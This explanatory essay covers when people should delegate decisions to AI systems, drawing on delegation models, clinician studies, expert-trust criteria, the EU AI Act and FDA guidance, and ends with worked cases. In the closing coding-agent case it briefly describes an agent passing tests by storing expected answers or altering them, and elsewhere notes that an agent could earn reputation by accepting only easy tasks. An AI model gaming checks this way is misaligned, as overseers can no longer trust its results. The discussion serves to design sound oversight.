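Knowing that a system fails in some cases is useful only if a person can recognise them. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, build a mathematical model of this limit. The person can observe some features of a case, and the machine can observe others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she has to keep or delegate the category as a whole. If she always makes the better choice, the expected loss is

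Σ P(C) × min{ℓ_H(C), ℓ_M(C)},

where the sum runs over her categories, P(C) is the share of cases in category C, and ℓ_H(C) and ℓ_M(C) are the average losses there if she or the machine decides.

The best machine to delegate to may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a traveller books 100 hotel stays, 60 for business and 40 for holidays. Business stays have fixed dates, so the traveller should always book them at once. For a holiday, the traveller should book if the price is low for the season and wait if it is high. Prices are low for half the stays of each type. The traveller knows the purpose of each stay but not whether the price is low, while the booking system has data on the price but not the purpose.

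One possible system always books at once. No system given only the price can be more accurate, because at high prices there are 30 business stays and 20 holidays. Another system books when the price is low and waits when it is high.

| Right decisions | Always books | Waits when the price is high |
|---|---|---|
| 60 business stays | 60 | 30 |
| 40 holidays | 20 | 40 |
| System alone | 80 | 70 |
| Traveller books business stays, system decides holidays | 80 | 100 |

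The traveller would get 80 right on her own, so the more accurate system adds nothing. The less accurate one gets the holidays right, and its poor results for business stays don't matter because she never delegates those.

Which system is better depends on which cases the person delegating can tell apart. A secretary who doesn't know the purpose of the stays can't tell them apart and has to delegate all 100 or none, so the system that always books is better for him. It is also better for a traveller who knows the purpose but not the second system's weakness, because if she delegates everything to the second system, she gets 70 right instead of 80. A system designed for well-informed users can be a worse choice for less informed ones.

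Greenwood and colleagues give a larger example with four categories on each side. Redesigning the machine to ignore the one category that the person handles perfectly reduces the average squared error from 54.5 to about 5.3. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general. A developer can instead observe where people use a system and retrain it for those cases, but this process may settle on a design that is not the best.

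The model assumes that the person knows who does better in each category, but participants in the experiments often didn't. The problem disappears if the traveller can tell the system that a stay is a holiday. Greenwood and colleagues allow for some communication, but they point out that people can't fully articulate their preferences, so the result matters most for knowledge that is hard to put into words.

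### Whether expertise protects

An expert should be better at supplying facts and checking results. To test how well radiologists resist wrong suggestions, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate mammograms on a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating, suggestion right | Correct rating, suggestion wrong |
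|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the very experienced ones gave the correct rating less than half the time. Only five radiologists were in that group, so its figures are uncertain. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. Still, they had the whole image and all the facts they needed to find the error.

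Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the group whose recommendations contained no deliberate errors. The errors lowered scores despite the physicians' medical training and general lessons about AI.

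Experts seem to be better than lay people at correcting an AI's errors. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Nourani and colleagues that found this. It also reports an experiment on whether people improve as they learn a task, in which 100 participants classified images with an AI's advice. Those who learned more were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. Example images helped participants learn, so people may gain some of this ability through practice.

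Expertise can also make people reject good advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared national security experts with lay people on forecasting questions. The experts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. Among the quiz teams, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. A strong team rejected too many right answers from its AIs, a weak one accepted too many wrong ones, and teams of middling ability balanced the two errors best.

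Domain knowledge should help an expert catch more exceptional cases, but overconfidence also makes her override the system more often in ordinary ones. She can't tell which effect matters more unless she has compared her own record with the system's.

### How a novice can choose an expert

People who know little about a domain have always had to decide which experts to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are easier than others for a user to apply to an AI system.

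Goldman accepted that a novice often can't judge an expert's argument directly. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply, and take this as indirect evidence of who knows more. This works badly for language models, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. In the quiz matches, players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, but signs of coherent reasoning better predicted which answers were right. Whether an explanation cited specific evidence from the question helped predict both what players chose and which answers were right. A novice can often check such a citation, because it takes no expertise to see whether the cited passage exists.

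An AI that had only read a doctor's notes added nothing by agreeing with her, and Goldman made the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Put formally, a second opinion that agrees with the first supports a claim only if

P(second agrees | first asserts it, claim true) > P(second agrees | first asserts it, claim false).

Agreement triples the odds that the claim is true if these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, but leaves them unchanged if both are 1. Two language models may have learned the same mistake from similar texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who investigated separately. The quiz teams gave this kind of agreement too much weight. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

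Third-party assessments include independent audits, regulators' approvals and published tests. They can be better than a human expert's credentials, because testers can give a system thousands of cases. But an assessment has to cover the way people will use the system. For example, a model that passes a medical exam may still be of little help to patients.

The test of interests applies mainly to the company behind the system. A traveller can find out whether the company earns a commission on the hotels its booking assistant recommends. Language models also tend to agree with the user. She can check for this by asking again as if she held the opposite view.

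Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence, and he explained how she could assess it without any expertise. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can still check the prediction by looking at the sky on that day. A user can build a similar record for an AI system by writing down its predictions and checking them against what happens. She can also ask it about things she already knows, though success there may not carry over to other subjects. An update can change the system, so an old record may no longer describe it.

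Goldman's tests help a person judge how far to believe an expert, but none of them would show that the expert is missing a fact about the case. A user can partly make up for this by asking a language model which facts would change its answer. The list may be incomplete, and she may not understand the items on it. But if the list for prednisone includes diabetes, the owner of a diabetic dog can see that it applies without any medical training.

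## Criteria for deciding when to rely on a recommendation

Few users of an AI system will estimate its break-even share of exceptional cases or count their own mistaken overrides. Researchers have published simpler criteria for deciding what to delegate, and lawmakers have set rules for people who oversee these systems.

### What people prefer to delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors to explain which tasks people want to hand to AI:

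- Motivation: whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable.
- Difficulty: how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how confident the person is of doing it well.
- Risk: whether someone must answer for mistakes, how likely they are and how much harm they do.
- Trust: whether the person thinks the AI is able to do the task and will act in their interests, and how much they need to understand its reasons.

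A survey asked online workers in the United States about 100 tasks. For each task, participants could choose to do it alone, lead with the AI's help, let the AI lead, or automate it fully. Across 992 usable responses, the most common choice was to lead with the AI's help, and no task had an average preference for full automation. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, while risk and motivation did not correlate significantly with it.

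These preferences don't show which arrangements work. People can trust a system that is bad at the task, as many participants in the film experiments did. Risk should affect the decision even if it did not predict what people said they wanted. Each task received only four or five responses per version of the survey, and people often disagreed, for instance about using AI to break up with a partner.

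In a newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with several steps. They again found that trust correlated with willingness to delegate. Many participants wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept the final say, which protects them only if that person examines the result before approving it.

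### Features of the task

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) focus on the task rather than the person. They list 11 task features, four of which matter most directly for reliance: verifiability (how easily someone can check the result), reversibility (how far its effects can be undone), criticality (how much harm a failure would do) and contextuality (how much outside information the task needs and how sensitive that information is). The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

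The table combines these features with the survey's factors, with risk included under criticality and reversibility. The measures are suggestions, since neither paper specifies how a user should apply its criteria.

| Criterion | Protects against | How to measure it | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Giving up an activity or skill the person values | Ask whether she would do it anyway or needs to stay in practice | Saving effort |
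| Difficulty | Keeping tasks that the system does better | Compare both on the same cases | Hard tasks are often hard to check |
| Trust | Using a system that is bad at the task | Use its record on similar cases | A good record may come from old conditions |
| Verifiability | Errors that nobody notices | Time the check and count how many planted errors it catches | The check may cost more than the task |
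| Reversibility | Lasting harm | Estimate the cost of repair and how long errors stay hidden | Waiting for approval can also do harm |
| Criticality | Too little care over serious decisions | Estimate the loss from each kind of error | Frequent approvals tire reviewers |
| Contextuality | Missing case facts | List the facts an experienced person would ask for and see which reach the system | Sharing more facts reduces privacy |

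Verifiability conflicts with cost when checking takes longer than the work itself. Let D be the time a person needs to do a task, I the time to write instructions, V the time to verify the result, and r the chance that she rejects it and has to do the task after all. Delegating saves time when

I + V < (1 − r)D.

If a task would take someone 60 minutes and the AI's work has a one in five chance of rejection, delegating saves time on average only when instructions and checking together take less than 48 minutes. With five minutes of instructions and 20 of checking, she saves 23 minutes on average. If checking takes 50 minutes, she loses seven. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that an elaborate delegation procedure can be more trouble than a short, routine, unimportant task is worth.

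She could also skip the check and accept some errors. If the result is wrong with probability p, the check catches a share s of errors, and an uncaught error costs L, checking is worthwhile when

psL > cost of the check.

If a recommendation has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and a check catches 80 per cent of errors, spending £10 on the check makes sense only if an error would cost more than £250.

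Criticality raises L, so it is a reason to check more, but a weaker reason to prefer a person to a system. If every error causes ten times the loss, both sides of the break-even formula grow tenfold, and whichever was better before is still better. The balance changes only when the loss from errors in exceptional cases grows relative to the loss from other errors.

How easy a mistake is to reverse depends partly on how people arrange the work and on when they catch the mistake. If an agent drafts an email for a person to send, she can easily correct a mistake before sending it. A shop can correct a wrong address in its records at no cost only before the parcel leaves.

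Tomašev and colleagues treat contextuality, or how much context a task needs, mainly as a privacy problem, because a system that needs more information exposes more of it. But a system is also more likely to lack a relevant fact about the case when the task needs a lot of context. Giving a model a patient's whole record reduces that risk but exposes more private information.

One proposal for tasks that are hard to verify is to split them until someone can check each part precisely, but this can hide facts that connect the parts. One agent might correctly summarise the rent clause of a lease and another the clause on leaving early, without either noticing that a late rent payment cancels the right to leave early.

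### Shifting authority as evidence accumulates

A decision to delegate can become wrong as the system or its surroundings change. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for changing a system's authority over time. An organisation keeps a reference process that it has validated independently, and acts on a mixture:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

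The organisation's reliance on the AI, α, ranges from 0, where it ignores the AI, to 1, where it delegates fully. The organisation updates its beliefs about its environment as evidence arrives, then chooses α by weighing the expected benefit of the AI's recommendation against several risks and costs. If only the AI's stated confidence increases, α stays the same, which protects against a system whose record doesn't justify its confidence.

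One of the risks is "Belief-at-Risk", which Dixon defines as

BaR = H(1 + D)C.

Here H is the organisation's uncertainty about its situation on a scale from 0 to 1, D is how far its beliefs have just moved, and C is the expected loss. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the market is in a bad state, in which case it would lose 10 units. If that belief is steady, BaR is about 0.47. If new evidence raises the chance to 40 per cent, all three terms rise and BaR reaches about 5.1, which under the rule is a much stronger reason to reduce α.

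If the firm becomes certain that the market is in the bad state, H is 0, which makes BaR 0 even though the expected loss is at its highest. An organisation should therefore not use BaR as its only warning, although other parts of the rule penalise financial risk and may still reduce α. Dixon says that other risk measures could replace BaR.

The main tests used simulated financial markets. Average annual growth over 500 runs per scenario was:

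| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails part-way | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule did about 8 percentage points a year better than following the AI alone when the AI failed, and about 3 points a year worse when the AI was perfect.

Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones. It scored best in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was always poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the reference process scored better. The scoring rewarded useful reliance and penalised risky delegation, so it measured roughly what the rule was built to do. The rule's average rank on investment return relative to risk only equalled that of a simple confidence threshold.

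A mixture makes sense for a portfolio, but not for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to admit a patient to hospital. A hospital would have to increase a system's authority in steps, for instance by recording its recommendations without showing them, then using them as advice, and finally letting it decide some cases. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar scheme and warn that an agent could earn a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Success in ordinary cases is therefore not enough reason to give a system authority over exceptional ones.

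Collecting this evidence also reduces the effort the system saves. Once all of a system's decisions go unchecked, its track record stops growing, so someone has to keep reviewing a sample of them.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many that affect jobs, education or credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets human overseers understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

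These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

Overseers can understand a system's limitations if the provider states them specifically. A general model has too many uses for any provider to list all its limits, so the organisation has to test the model on its own task.

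People can also stay aware of automation bias, but Peters and Scharlau's test of cautious instructions suggests that this may achieve little. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the Act's awareness requirement is to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A notice from the provider cannot make up for an employer giving an overseer 300 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each.

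The competence that Article 26 requires is harder to establish than a qualification. Even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An organisation could test its overseers by planting known errors among real cases and measuring the two rates needed for the override condition, which are how often overseers catch the errors and how often they reject good recommendations.

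Overseers can also lose competence because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, people who handle only the rare difficult cases lose the practice that routine work gave them. They suggest deliberately assigning these people some routine tasks. Overseers' authority also needs protection, because an overseer who expects blame for every override that turns out badly has less authority in practice than she has formally.

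### Whether clinicians can review the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) addresses the narrower question of which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must enable health professionals to independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The guidance is not binding, and it does not cover when a doctor should follow a recommendation.

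According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that the agency also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

The FDA regulates some software more strictly when its predictions are urgent. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements, but it still oversees similar software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also oversees software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers instead of professionals.

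Clinicians can do part of what the review condition assumes by comparing the listed inputs and patient population with their own patient. But a doctor can't work out in her head how dozens of inputs produced a score, and she can't learn from any description of the software that her patient has stopped taking a medicine.

Software that fails the condition remains a medical device. It is not banned, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The condition is therefore compatible with London's argument for relying on well-tested systems.

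### A fixed order for applying the criteria

The criteria are easier to use as a sequence of questions:

1. Does the system have the facts and the purpose that matter to this decision?
2. How much harm would an error do, and could someone undo it?
3. Can someone check the result, and is the check worth its cost?
4. How well has the system done on similar cases, compared with whoever would decide otherwise?
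5. What does the law require, and can the people responsible do it?

Facts come first because even a careful check is wasted if the answer addresses the wrong question. Harm comes before checking because it determines how much a check is worth. The list omits motivation because enjoying a task may be a good reason to keep it but doesn't indicate whether a recommendation is right.

### A contract clause checked by a non-lawyer

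A baker is about to sign a five-year lease on a shop at £2,000 a month. She asks a general language model whether one clause lets her leave after three years, and the model's answer is yes.

Definitions and conditions elsewhere in the lease may limit the clause, so the AI needs the whole lease. She can upload it and say where the shop is and why she might leave, but she may not know about a local rule that matters. If the answer is wrong, she could owe two more years' rent (£48,000). She can still back out, but only until she signs.

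She can confirm that the passages the model quotes are really in the lease. She can't judge how a court would read them. Suppose a lawyer charges £400 and would catch 80 per cent of such errors. The review is worth paying for if the chance that the model is wrong exceeds

400 / (0.8 × 48,000) ≈ 1 per cent.

She has no record of the model's answers about leases that could show its error rate is that low. No human oversight rule requires anyone else to check this answer either.

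She should ask a lawyer to check the advice before she signs. The model can still save her money by finding the relevant passages and suggesting questions. The answer would change if less money were at stake. If the landlord agreed plainly in writing that she could leave at any time with a month's notice, an error would cost about £2,000. At a 5 per cent chance of error, a lawyer's review would save her only £80 on average, and she could reasonably take the model's advice without it.

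### A risk score moved to a new hospital

A hospital wants to use a score designed to predict which ward patients will deteriorate within a day. The score worked well at the hospital that developed it.

The new hospital may measure blood pressure less often or move patients to intensive care sooner, so the same number in a record can mean something different there. An error can kill a patient and often can't be undone. Nurses also see signs that are never recorded, such as a patient suddenly looking worse.

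The hospital can test the score as a whole, even though nobody can check a single prediction in time. It can calculate scores for several months without showing them to staff, then compare them with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis score at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

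The test has to be large. If 5 per cent of patients deteriorate, a test on 2,000 patients will include about 100 who do. If the score flags 80 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. If ten of the 100 have asthma and it flags eight, the range for patients with asthma is 49 to 94 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. Doctors should therefore also look for groups that the hospital treats unusually, like the pneumonia patients with asthma.

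The first hospital's record can justify running this test, but not using the score on patients. In the United States, a prediction about the next 24 hours resembles the FDA's example of software that remains a medical device. In the EU, if the score is part of a medical device in the high-risk class, the hospital will have to assign competent people to oversee it from August 2028, though it has good reason to do so now.

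The new hospital should first check how accurate the score is on its own patients. If the score detects fewer of the patients who deteriorate than the nurses already do, and few that the nurses miss, the hospital should decline it. If the score passes, staff should treat it as advice and remain free to call a doctor about a patient with a low score.

### A coding agent working under full tests

A software firm asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to speed up its product's invoice calculations. An extensive set of automatic tests compares the new program's results with known correct ones.

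The agent can read the existing code and learn much of its purpose from the tests. Both may still omit something, such as the fact that a customer's software depends on an old rounding rule. The agent works on a separate copy of the product and has no access to customer data. If a fault gets through, the firm can restore the previous version within an hour.

Tomašev and colleagues give code with suitable tests as an example of work that can be verified automatically. But passing the tests proves only that the program works in the cases they cover. The agent might also pass them in an unwanted way, for example by storing the expected answers. The firm should prevent the agent from changing the tests and hide some of them from it.

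Suppose the agent makes 200 changes, 20 of them are faulty, and the tests catch 95 per cent of the faults, so one faulty change gets through. Having a person review each change for half an hour would take 100 hours and avoid a one-hour repair. The agent's past record matters less here than in the other two cases because the tests run on every change. The AI Act's oversight articles and the FDA guidance probably do not apply to an ordinary invoicing program.

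The firm should delegate this work and accept changes that pass the tests. That answer would change if the agent could alter anything that restoring the old code would not repair. With write access to the customer database, for example, it could cause a fault that might take 500 hours to fix. The 100 hours of review would then be worthwhile if reviewers caught more than a fifth of such faults. The firm could avoid most of that work by withholding access to the database, or by requiring approval only for changes that use it.
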